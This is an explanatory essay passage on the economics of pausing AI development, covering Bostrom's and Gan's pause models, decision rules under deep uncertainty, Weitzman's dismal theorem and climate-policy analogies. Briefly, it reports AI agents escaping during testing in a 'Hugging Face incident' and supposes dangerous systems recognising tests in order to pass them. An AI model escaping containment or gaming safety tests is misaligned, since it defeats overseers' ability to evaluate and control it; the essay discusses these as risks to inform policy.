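Anyone who survives the launch can expect another 1/m₁ years of life. During a short wait, safety research lowers the chance of failure at a rate of rp a year, which is worth rp/m₁ years of life to each person, and people also live through the wait itself. Against that, people die at the rate m₀, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of 1/m₁ more years. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

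rp/m₁ + 1 > m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Rearranging gives the rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If r is 0.2, the risk falls by about 18 percent a year and the threshold is about 11 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, people should wait about 7.7 years. About 17 percent of them would die during the wait, but life expectancy at the start would be about 1,040 years, compared with 700 if they launched at once. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, the threshold would be 97 percent.

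The table gives the best wait for different starting risks and speeds of safety progress, from Bostrom's calculations.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
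| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

If the risk falls very quickly, the wait is short because the risk soon becomes acceptable. The wait can also be short if the risk falls very slowly, because waiting then reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year. If it falls by less than about 2.3 percent a year, launching at once is best.

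If safety research reduces the risk slowly, the best length for a pause depends heavily on how people value the future. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year. People who don't discount the future should launch immediately, while those who discount it by 3 percent a year should wait 29 years. If the second group also expects life after the launch to be twice as good, they should launch immediately too. If the risk halves every year instead, the same three sets of values give waits of 3.9, 3.9 and 3.2 years. People who disagree about values could therefore agree on a pause if they expected safety research to reduce the risk quickly.

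Bostrom's rule counts only people alive today. He cites an earlier model by Damon Binder (2021) in which the goal is instead to maximise humanity's chance of survival. There, m₀ is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and m₁ is zero because a successful launch removes that risk. If m₀ is 0.1 percent and r is again 0.2, the threshold for launching is a 0.5 percent risk, and the wait from a 50 percent risk is 23 years. A government that cared only about its own survival, and put its chance of being destroyed at 1 percent a year, would launch once the risk fell to just under 5 percent.

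### Waiting for economic growth

When the benefit of AI is economic growth, the best pause depends on how much people value being richer. Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) models how long to run a dangerous but productive AI. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends that model by adding economic growth without AI and the chance to make the AI safer by pausing first.

Running the AI is a less attractive gamble if growth would be 2 percent a year without it. With nearly log utility, 10 percent growth with AI and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, that 2 percent growth cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. In another of Houlden's cases, it means society should not run the AI at all.

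Houlden then considers a six-month pause before running an AI that produces 30 percent growth. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Its effect ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent of the future's total value to a gain of 3.27 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent.

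Houlden also looked for the best length of pause when each year of pausing lowers the risk by 10 or 20 percent, and at first found that few cases justified any pause. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction because the code had found local optima, which are better than nearby choices but not necessarily the best overall. Using new code, Houlden found that pausing was worthwhile in more cases.

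On Houlden's assumptions, a direct calculation gives a best policy of pausing for about 14 years and then running the AI for about six. This is for a relative risk aversion of 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and a risk that falls by about 10 percent for each year of pausing. The policy raises the total value of the future by only about 1 percent compared with running the AI at once, and a pause of 10 or 20 years is nearly as good. But a model limited to short pauses would miss most of the benefit.

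### The case for a short, late pause

So far, safety research has progressed at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will speed up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. Before that, in what he calls Phase 1, they have to study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. He divides Phase 2, which begins when the system is ready, into a few weeks or months of very rapid progress (2a), about a year of fast progress (2b), several years at roughly the Phase 1 pace (2c) and an indefinite period of slow, fundamental research (2d).

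In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the AI system already exists, and safety research lowers the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years and 2 percent after that. A risk of 50 percent would fall to 35 percent after 3.6 months and 26 percent after 1.3 years, but it would take another five years to reach 20 percent. The best pause ends just as research slows down, which is after 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more.

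If early safety research is slow and late research is fast, it can even be better to hurry through Phase 1 and use some of the time saved for a pause. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally be ready in five years, the risk starts at 20 percent, and safety research lowers it by 10 percent a year until the system is ready. If developers could instead build the system immediately, Bostrom's best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

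This advice depends on untested assumptions. Bostrom chose the rates of progress to show what would follow if research sped up, rather than estimating them from data. The model has no step hazard in Phase 1, so rushing to the finished system doesn't increase the danger. It also treats the system as harmless until launch, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. A company might therefore be unable to study a much stronger system safely for a year. If it can't, the late pause would come when holding the system was most dangerous.

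The best length for a pause also depends on how likely people are to die of other causes during it. Near-superintelligent systems might help terrorists make biological weapons or make a major war more likely. If the death rate doubled when such systems became available, the best pause with a starting risk of 20 percent would fall from 1.3 years to about 7 months. If other medical advances gave people a life expectancy of 1,400 years without a launch, the best pause with a starting risk of 50 percent would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 if people also discounted the future by 1.5 percent a year instead of 3.

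### Letting test results decide

A date fixed in advance doesn't reflect what people learn during the pause. In Bostrom's last model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its initial risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, each equally likely. Safety research lowers the risk through the same phases as before. Each time the risk falls by another 20 percent, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

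The seven starting risk levels average 50 percent. Each has fallen by a fifth by the first test, so the average is then 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers that average to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The test is good at identifying very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing moderately dangerous ones, because a system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent.

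Bostrom then works backwards from the latest possible launch date to find the best decision for every date and every set of test results. Under the resulting adaptive policy, developers launch early after a run of passed tests and keep working after failures. In the scenario where the system already exists, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years. With tests, developers wait 1.4 years on average if the initial risk was really 1 percent and 8.9 years if it was really 99 percent.

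Testing can make the pause longer or shorter. In that scenario it raises the average wait to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If research in Phase 2c is twice as productive, testing instead cuts the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. In both cases, testing improves Bostrom's measure of well-being by only about 3 or 4 percent. He attributes the small gain partly to the assumption that the tests are few and insensitive.

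The model also assumes that systems can't recognise the tests. If the most dangerous systems could, they would pass repeatedly, and developers following this policy would launch them early. In that case, a fixed pause would be safer.

### What a month of waiting is worth

Gan models the danger from existing AI systems while researchers work, which Bostrom's models leave out. The model covers a "takeoff period" that ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. Following the AI Futures Project, it assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries an illustrative 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the model, a company divides its compute among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research.

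Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = σ(F) × y(s).

Here σ(F) is the knowledge gained in a month from a model of capability F when the usual share of compute goes to safety. The multiplier y(s) is 1 at that usual share and rises with the share, s, but with diminishing returns. In the scenario, raising safety's share of compute from the usual 5 percent to 100 percent makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. Accumulated knowledge, S, multiplies all hazard by e^(−S), so adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

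Now suppose that the company pauses, then follows its original path at its original speed. The hazard saved per month of pause, when the pause begins, is

v = mA − w.

Here m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard during a pause. A pause stops step hazard, but people are still exposed to the current model's state hazard.

At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month of waiting is worth 0.117. The table applies Gan's formulas to later dates.

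| Month | Hazard still ahead | Saved by a month's research | Hazard of a month standing still | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

After month 15.9, the value of waiting is negative, because the current model is itself dangerous by then and new knowledge can reduce less of the remaining hazard. If the company moves its capability-research compute to safety during the pause, researchers learn 2.16 times as fast as usual, and waiting is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, they learn half as fast as usual, and waiting is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

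These inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project and illustrative choices by Gan, not measurements. The project guessed that a cap on risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan set safety productivity to match that guess, treating the cap as a 12-month pause at the start. The drop is therefore not evidence that a year-long pause would work that well.

Gan's pause also has no natural end. As researchers learn, the danger of standing still and the benefit of further learning shrink in the same proportion, so if the first month is worthwhile, every later month is too. Gan proves that, when only the total hazard matters, the best pause is either none or the longest allowed. The maximum in the scenario is 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Bostrom's pauses eventually end because research slows down and people die of other causes. Gan's pause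 could also have a best length short of the maximum if safety research became less productive during it.

### When a later start is better

Under the basic assumptions, the company should pause at the beginning. A 12-month pause at that point, with capability-research compute moved to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. A later start could be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects, or if what researchers learn from weak models doesn't apply to stronger ones.

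Gan tests both possibilities. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period but all knowledge carries over, the company should still pause immediately. If productivity stays constant but half the knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time to start is month 2.1, though waiting until then has almost no benefit. If productivity triples and half the knowledge becomes useless, the best start is month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately.

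Month 9.2 is halfway through the period, but by Gan's formulas AI has made only about 18 percent of its total gain in capability by then, because progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. Bostrom's late pause comes after developers have built the final system. In Gan's scenario, a pause that late would come when standing still is most dangerous. The two recommendations differ largely because Bostrom assumes that developers can hold the finished system safely. If they can, and the system makes safety research much faster, a late pause looks good. Otherwise an earlier pause is better.

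The best time to start a pause also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If the takeoff lasts 36 months and half the knowledge becomes useless, the company should start the pause in month 21.3 instead of month 2.1. A company that did not know how fast AI would improve could therefore miss the best date by many months. In the 18-month scenario, though, pausing at the start loses at most about 3 percentage points compared with a perfectly timed pause. A pause after month 15.9 could increase the danger, so the company would do better to pause too early than too late.

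### How a pause can backfire

The most familiar objection to a pause is compute overhang. Chipmakers and data-centre companies may keep adding compute while training is stopped, and researchers may keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers could advance much faster than before, and society would have had little experience with the intermediate systems. Bostrom warns that, in an extreme case, a pause might last until people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

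Gan finds that an overhang could also reduce the danger. Suppose safety research achieves nothing, and a company pauses for 12 months at the start while its compute keeps doubling every six months. It then gets through the takeoff period in about 11 months instead of 18 and finishes 5.2 months late. The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the company then spends less time with each dangerous model, which subtracts 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by nearly 5 percentage points. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises the risk instead, because the company spends the year with a more dangerous model.

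This result depends on step hazard staying the same at any speed, which is doubtful because engineers in a hurry have less time for testing and repair. If the faster pace raised the total step hazard by a quarter, the benefit would disappear. The company can avoid the problem by resuming at its original speed. After a year's pause, it would need 12.5 percent of its compute to do so, instead of 50 percent, and could use the rest for safety research or customers. The danger of an overhang therefore depends on whether anything limits the speed of training after the pause.

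A pause can also leave a dangerous model in use. In Gan's scenario, stopping training in month 17 adds risk because the company's current model keeps running. If restrictions removed about 70 percent of the risk from that model without slowing research, a month's pause would leave the total risk roughly unchanged. Researchers might need the model for their work, so some restrictions would also reduce what they learned. But a company that pauses late should at least consider limiting the use of its existing models, including inside the company.

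Stopping training does not ensure that anyone does useful safety research. Researchers may lack good ideas, or the company may use the freed compute to serve more customers. Anyone calling for a pause should therefore say what researchers would do with the time and compute.

Bostrom also lists political dangers. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to accept one later, when it would help more. A pause with an exemption for national security might move AI work into secret military programmes. Efforts to win a pause might also provoke AI companies into playing down the risks. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but several concern failed attempts to obtain one and do not show that a well-enforced pause would be harmful.

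Ending a pause may be difficult too. Bostrom compares decision-makers to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Those who are neither old nor ill may always prefer to leave the launch to their successors, who will have the same reason to delay. A pause by a single leading company is less likely to last too long, because it loses its purpose once a competitor catches up. But this time limit also restricts how much the company can learn, and Bostrom estimates that the current leader, if there is one, is only a few months ahead.

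## What if the probabilities themselves cannot be trusted?

The models of when to pause require a probability of catastrophe, or at least a list of possible probabilities with a weight on each. A fire insurer can get such numbers by counting past fires. Economists call it *risk* when people know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Under *deep uncertainty*, people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to problems this ill-defined.

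Informed estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from a few percent to 75 percent. If half the experts said 5 percent and half said 75, the average would be 40 percent, which none of them believes. The estimates also rest on conflicting assumptions about how AI will develop, so collecting more of them would not bring the average closer to the truth. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) calls such contradictory predictions "dueling certitudes" and recommends that researchers report the whole range of results that credible assumptions allow, even if decision-makers would prefer a single number.

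### Four rules for choosing

Decision-makers still need a way to choose when they have only a range of probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write that nearly everyone agrees on only one step, discarding any option that is never better than some other option and is sometimes worse. They write that there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, but no single best one.

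The table compares four of these rules, using invented payoffs. Training at full speed is very good if the risk is low and very bad if it is high, while a pause is worth zero in both cases. The last four columns give the figure each rule uses.

| Policy | Risk low | Risk high | Average, 30% chance of high risk | Worst payoff | Worst average, 10–50% chance | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
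| Full speed | 100 | −100 | 40 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Slow down | 60 | −30 | 33 | −30 | 15 | 40 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

*Expected value* uses one averaged probability. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that the risk is high range from 10 to 50 percent and average 30 percent. Full speed is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 and slowing down is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 30 = 33, so full speed wins. But slowing down would win if the average were 37 percent, and nobody can estimate the probability precisely enough to tell 30 percent from 37.

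The *maximin* rule is to choose the option with the best worst payoff, regardless of probabilities. Here that option is the pause, and it would be even if full speed were worth a million when the risk was low. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) gives an example in which following maximin means keeping the existing policy, whatever the evidence about the new one. A review of climate economics, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), finds the rule often too conservative.

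Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), proposed a rule between these two. The decision-maker works out each option's expected value under every probability in a set and judges the option by the lowest result. In the table, full speed and slowing down both do worst when the chance of high risk is 50 percent. Full speed is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0 and slowing down is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the rule favors slowing down.

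People often choose in roughly this way. If an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on red than on yellow, which suggests they think the probability of yellow is below one third. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "black or red", which suggests they think it is above one third. No single probability fits both choices, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does, because the preferred bet has the better worst case each time.

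The rule's weakness is that someone has to decide which probabilities belong in the set. If the highest probability in the set were 75 percent, the worst average for slowing down would be −7.5 and the rule would choose the pause. One pessimistic forecaster could therefore determine the choice. The rule is the same as expected value when the set contains only one probability, and the same as maximin when it contains every probability from 0 to 100 percent.

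*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of what would have been best in hindsight. If the risk turns out to be low, a pause has a regret of 100, because full speed would have earned 100. If the risk turns out to be high, full speed has a regret of 100. Slowing down has a regret of 40 if the risk is low and 30 if it is high. Its greatest regret is therefore 40, the smallest of the three, so slowing down is the minimax regret choice.

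Minimax regret gives a missed benefit the same weight as an equal loss, so it doesn't automatically favour caution. But its choice can depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose someone adds a crash programme to protect society from AI, with a payoff of 100 if the risk is high and −100 if it is low. The greatest regret is now 200 for the programme, 200 for full speed, 130 for slowing down and 100 for the pause. The rule switches from slowing down to pausing, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

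Policymakers can use averages where the probabilities are credible and regret where they are not. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy. It averages over uncertain numbers within each economic model, then looks for the policy that minimises the greatest regret across models with different assumptions about how the world works. This favours faster emissions cuts. A similar approach might suit AI, where people disagree more about which model to believe than about the inputs to any one model.

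### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) found that even under ordinary expected utility, doubt about probabilities could dominate the decision, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Suppose the growth rate of people's consumption follows a normal bell curve. If people knew how wide the curve was, extreme disasters would be too rare to matter much. But they have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations, few of which are disasters, so they must allow for the chance that the curve is wider than it looks. Averaging over the possible widths gives Student's t-distribution, which looks much like the normal curve in the middle but has far fatter tails. With ten observations, a known average and a standard starting assumption about the width, the chance that growth falls below average by more than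 five times the estimated spread is about 1 in 3,700, compared with about 1 in 3.5 million on a normal curve with that spread.

Extra consumption is also worth more to people the poorer they become. To find what one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is worth today, Weitzman multiplies its value in each possible future by that future's probability and adds up the results. Apart from a constant for discounting, this is

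∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy,

where y is the logarithm of future consumption compared with today's, f(y) is its probability density and η is relative risk aversion. As y falls, the first factor grows exponentially. The second shrinks only like 1/|y|^(n+k), where n is the number of observations and k reflects what people knew beforehand. However large n is, the exponential eventually wins and the total is infinite. In the limit, people would give up everything they have to avoid the danger.

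Real people would not do that, so Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, below which everybody dies. The total is then finite, but it depends on λ, the value people put on survival as a multiple of their consumption. With a relative risk aversion of 2, his formulas imply that society would give up a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of its consumption to remove a probability q of catastrophe. For a probability of 0.5 percent, this share is 33 percent if λ is 100, 83 percent if it is 1,000 and 98 percent if it is 10,000. Weitzman thought λ was about 100 for one person's life and should be much higher for civilisation, but nobody knows how much higher.

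### Nordhaus's reply, and extinction

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). An infinite loss requires both fat tails and harm that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus finds this second condition unrealistic, because a society that valued consumption this way would spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision.

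The tail must also be fat enough that harm grows faster than its probability falls. Nordhaus looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated how quickly they become rarer as they get worse. On his figures, the expected value would be infinite only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but the data include no cases of losing control of an AI system.

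Capping losses, or the uncertain quantity that drives them, also removes the infinity. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts this but replies that the answer then depends on where and how the analyst cuts off the tail. Nordhaus suggests checking the analysis by repeating it with rarer and rarer events included. If the best policy stops changing, the analysis can be trusted to that extent, but if it keeps changing, no best policy exists.

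Extinction puts a natural cap on losses because each person can die only once. As long as people put a finite value on survival, the expected loss is at most that value times the probability of extinction, though it may still be very large. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption even when the long-run extinction risk looks almost negligible. The worst loss might be greater than extinction, however, since Nordhaus's list of possible extreme events includes "robotic enslavement," which some people would consider worse than death.

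The cap makes the range of AI risk estimates matter less. With λ at 1,000, society would pay 98 percent of its consumption to remove a 5 percent risk and 99.9 percent to remove a 75 percent risk. These figures assume that the whole risk can be removed, which nobody is offering to do. Nordhaus points out that the theorem contains no policies, so it can't show which one to choose. If nothing could be done about the worst asteroids, they would not affect the choice of policy, however terrible they were. Similarly, any AI risk that a slower pace would not reduce does not affect the choice of how fast to train.

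Without a cap, the theorem would not help anyone choose a speed. If survival had infinite value, full speed, slowing down and pausing would all have an infinite expected loss, since each leaves some chance of extinction. Weitzman asked whether taking his principle too literally would "freeze all progress", and how to compare the fat tail of a danger with the fat tails of its proposed remedies.

### The precautionary principle

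Environmental law responds to deep uncertainty with the *precautionary principle*. Its weak form, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Strong forms require people to hold back from an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. The UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982 applied this rule to activities whose possible harms are not fully understood, and a 1998 meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread, in the United States, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

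Few people object to the weak form of the precautionary principle, which rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing about AI but doesn't determine how much to do. The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because the science is unsettled, the existential threat from AI is the kind that could, in theory, require precautionary regulation. It also notes that opponents of regulation cite the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

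The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and other critics object that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. It rules out training a more capable model because nobody can prove that doing so is safe. It also rules out a pause, which might let a more reckless developer take the lead or delay a medicine that would have stopped a pandemic. Anyone who applies the principle only to training has already chosen to worry about the dangers of training over those of a pause.

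Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that it applies only above a threshold and that the response should be proportionate to the threat. An Australian court held that the principle applies only when there is both a threat of serious or irreversible damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. France's Charter for the Environment calls for temporary measures proportionate to the risk. On this reading, a possible permanent loss of control over AI triggers the principle, while revenue lost during a pause does not.

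The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes a narrower version, which uses maximin only when three conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable results. The threat must also be realistic. This answers the objection in many cases, because most options don't meet all the conditions. For frontier AI, the second condition is the doubtful one. A healthy person in a rich country might care little about what faster progress would add, but somebody dying of a disease that AI could help to cure would care a great deal. Gardiner's version also fails if a pause itself might lead to extinction, for instance by making a war over AI more likely, because people then need probabilities again to compare the two dangers.

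### Looking for policies that rarely fail

*Robust decision making* begins with the policies instead of the probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with planning for a single best-estimate future. Analysts list candidate policies and use a computer to test each in thousands of possible futures. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again. The aim is a policy that does tolerably well in almost every future, even if it is rarely the best choice.

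A very small version can be done by hand. As in Gan's model, a year's pause lowers the total hazard if r × A is greater than W, where A is the hazard still ahead, r is the share of it that safety research removes, and W is the hazard from existing models during the pause. Setting A to 0.3, 0.7 or 1.4 (a 26, 50 or 75 percent chance of catastrophe), r to 10, 25 or 50 percent, and W to 0.02, 0.06 or 0.2 gives 27 combinations. The pause lowers the hazard in 20 of them.

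Six of the seven failures occur when W is 0.2, so limiting the use of existing models, the remedy already suggested for a late pause, could help here too. If the limits removed 70 percent of W without slowing the research, the policy would succeed in 26 of the 27 cases. People can identify this weakness and its remedy without agreeing on whether the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent or 75 percent.

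The 20 successes do not mean that the pause has a 74 percent chance of working, because nothing shows that the cases are equally likely. The result also depends on which cases are included. A sceptic might add an A of 0.03, or about a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. The pause alone would fail in all nine new cases, and adding the limits would make it succeed in only two. The test also counts any reduction in hazard as a success, whatever the drawbacks of the delay. Analysts can include those drawbacks and many more cases, but they can't test futures that nobody has thought of.

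Planners have used robust decision making for climate policy, but its use for AI seems to have barely begun. A 2026 forum proposal, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, calls for software that would test AI policies in tens of thousands of scenarios, including a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that cuts off the supply of advanced chips. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The proposal would pair the tests with *signposts*, observable signs that a policy is entering conditions in which it fails, so that organisations could prepare their responses. The author warns that governments and companies may keep the relevant information secret until it is too late to prepare, and that if many think tanks used the same model, they might all make the same mistake.

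## Can the methods used for climate and other hazards be applied to AI?

Researchers could test AI policies in simulated futures by borrowing from climate economists, who have built computer models for a similar purpose since the early 1990s. Their main tool is the *integrated assessment model*, which combines a model of the economy with a model of a hazard. They use it to find the policy that best balances economic output against damage from the hazard. The best-known example is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which Nordhaus developed and has revised many times.

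### How DICE works

DICE treats the world as one economy with one planner. Capital and labour produce output, Y, and production emits carbon dioxide in the amount

E = σ(1 − μ)Y.

Here σ is emissions per unit of output and μ is the share of emissions that the planner chooses to prevent, for example by replacing coal plants. Emissions add to the carbon in the air, which slowly raises the temperature. At T degrees above the pre-industrial level, warming destroys a share of output that in the 2023 version is about

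D = 0.00347 × T².

This comes to 3.1 percent of output at 3°C and 12.5 percent at 6°C. Preventing emissions (*abatement*) also uses output. People consume or invest what remains, and investment makes the next period's economy larger.

A computer then searches for the path of abatement and investment that gives the highest total well-being over several centuries, with later well-being discounted. On the best path, preventing the last tonne costs as much as the future damage that tonne would cause, which economists call the *social cost of carbon*. A carbon tax at that level would lead firms to the same path. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) calculate that the best tax in DICE is $132 a tonne in 2050 and $356 in 2100. In 2050, a firm would therefore prevent a tonne if doing so cost $100, but pay the tax if it cost $150.

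The best path still leaves 23 percent of emissions in place in 2100. Bauer et al. (2024) note in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* that this path warms the planet well beyond the Paris Agreement's 1.5 and 2°C targets, and that this has led people to question the authority of such models.

### Learning from the thermometer

The planner in the standard version of DICE knows how the climate works. In Kelly and Kolstad's *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution* (1999), the planner doesn't know how much heat the ocean can absorb, and so doesn't know how temperature responds to greenhouse gases. The planner has to learn this from yearly temperatures, which also vary randomly with the weather. This took about 90 years, according to Kelly and Tan's *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (2013). Later studies found that learning the *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse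 gases, is also very slow.

Suppose two hypotheses predict yearly temperatures that differ by d, and the weather varies with a standard deviation of s. Starting from even odds and updating by Bayes' rule, it takes about 6(s/d)² years on average to reduce the probability of the wrong hypothesis to 5 percent. That is 24 years if d is half of s and 216 years if d is a sixth of s.

By the same formula, people can rule out extreme hypotheses much sooner than they can choose between moderate ones. In Kelly and Tan's model, the planner starts with a best estimate of 2.76°C for the climate sensitivity and needs 50 to 100 years to learn the true value to within 5 percent, but only about 17 years, on average, to become almost certain that the sensitivity is not in the extreme upper range.

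Ruling out the extremes matters most for policy. A planner who is uncertain and expects to learn nothing emits 38 percent less at the start than one who knows the climate sensitivity. A planner who expects to learn emits only 19 percent less, because they can cut further later if the sensitivity turns out to be high.

Karp and Zhang (2001), in *Bayesian Learning and the Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, found a much smaller effect. In their model, the best level of emissions depends heavily on what people believe now but hardly at all on whether they expect to learn more about the damage. The two results may be compatible, because Kelly and Tan find that uncertainty hardly affects policy unless it has a fat tail, so learning changes policy in their model mainly by shrinking that tail.

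A lack of bad news is also weaker evidence of safety when the hazard is still small. Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, conclude that the carbon price should grow faster than the economy as long as past warming has been too slight to reveal much about the damage. Once the planet is warm enough that severe effects would probably have appeared, their absence is reassuring and the price should grow more slowly. Safe months with weak AI models, like years of slight warming, reveal little about the danger.

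### Sunk costs on both sides

Climate policy involves both of the irreversibilities that Pindyck described. Carbon stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to emit less now. But a power company that replaces a coal plant can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild, and that is a reason to invest less in abatement. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analyses the tension between the two. Another of Kolstad's papers from that year, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves people more flexible.

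In climate policy, most of the sunk costs are in abatement equipment, whereas AI companies spend far more on data centres for training and running models than on safety. A company that has just built a data centre has a strong reason to keep using it. Building data centres more slowly would avoid some of that pressure, while stopping after they are built would leave expensive equipment idle. Money spent on safety research is also hard to recover, but much of the research would remain useful if AI turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

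### Unknown thresholds

In DICE, damage rises smoothly and the climate has no sudden changes. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, added a temperature threshold that permanently changes the climate if the planet crosses it, either by making warming more sensitive to carbon or by weakening the oceans and forests that absorb carbon. The planner doesn't know where the threshold is. At first, every temperature between the highest so far and 4.27°C is equally likely, so the chance of crossing it while warming from T to a new high of T′ is

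h = (T′ − T) / (4.27 − T).

Warming by another 0.1°C carries a 3 percent chance of crossing the threshold if the planet is at 1°C, and an 8 percent chance if it is at 3°C. The chance grows because each rise that doesn't cross the threshold shows the planner that the threshold must be higher, which concentrates the remaining probability in a smaller range. This is a pure step hazard, meaning that the chance of crossing drops to zero if the temperature stops rising.

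The future cost of emitting one more tonne of carbon now has three parts:

(1 − h) × c₀ + h × c₁ + Δh × L.

Here c₀ is the harm from the tonne if the planet has not crossed the threshold, c₁ is the harm if it has, Δh is how much the tonne raises the chance of crossing, and L is the total loss from crossing. A model without thresholds includes only c₀.

In the 2012 version, the threshold raised the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 a tonne to $13.50 if crossing it would double the climate sensitivity, and to $14 if it would severely weaken the absorption of carbon. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (2014), reports that thresholds raise the tax by more as time passes and lower peak warming by up to 0.5°C. On the 2012 assumptions, the planner still accepts about a 58 percent chance of crossing the threshold before temperatures peak, down from about 73 percent, even in the case with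 the largest reduction in warming.

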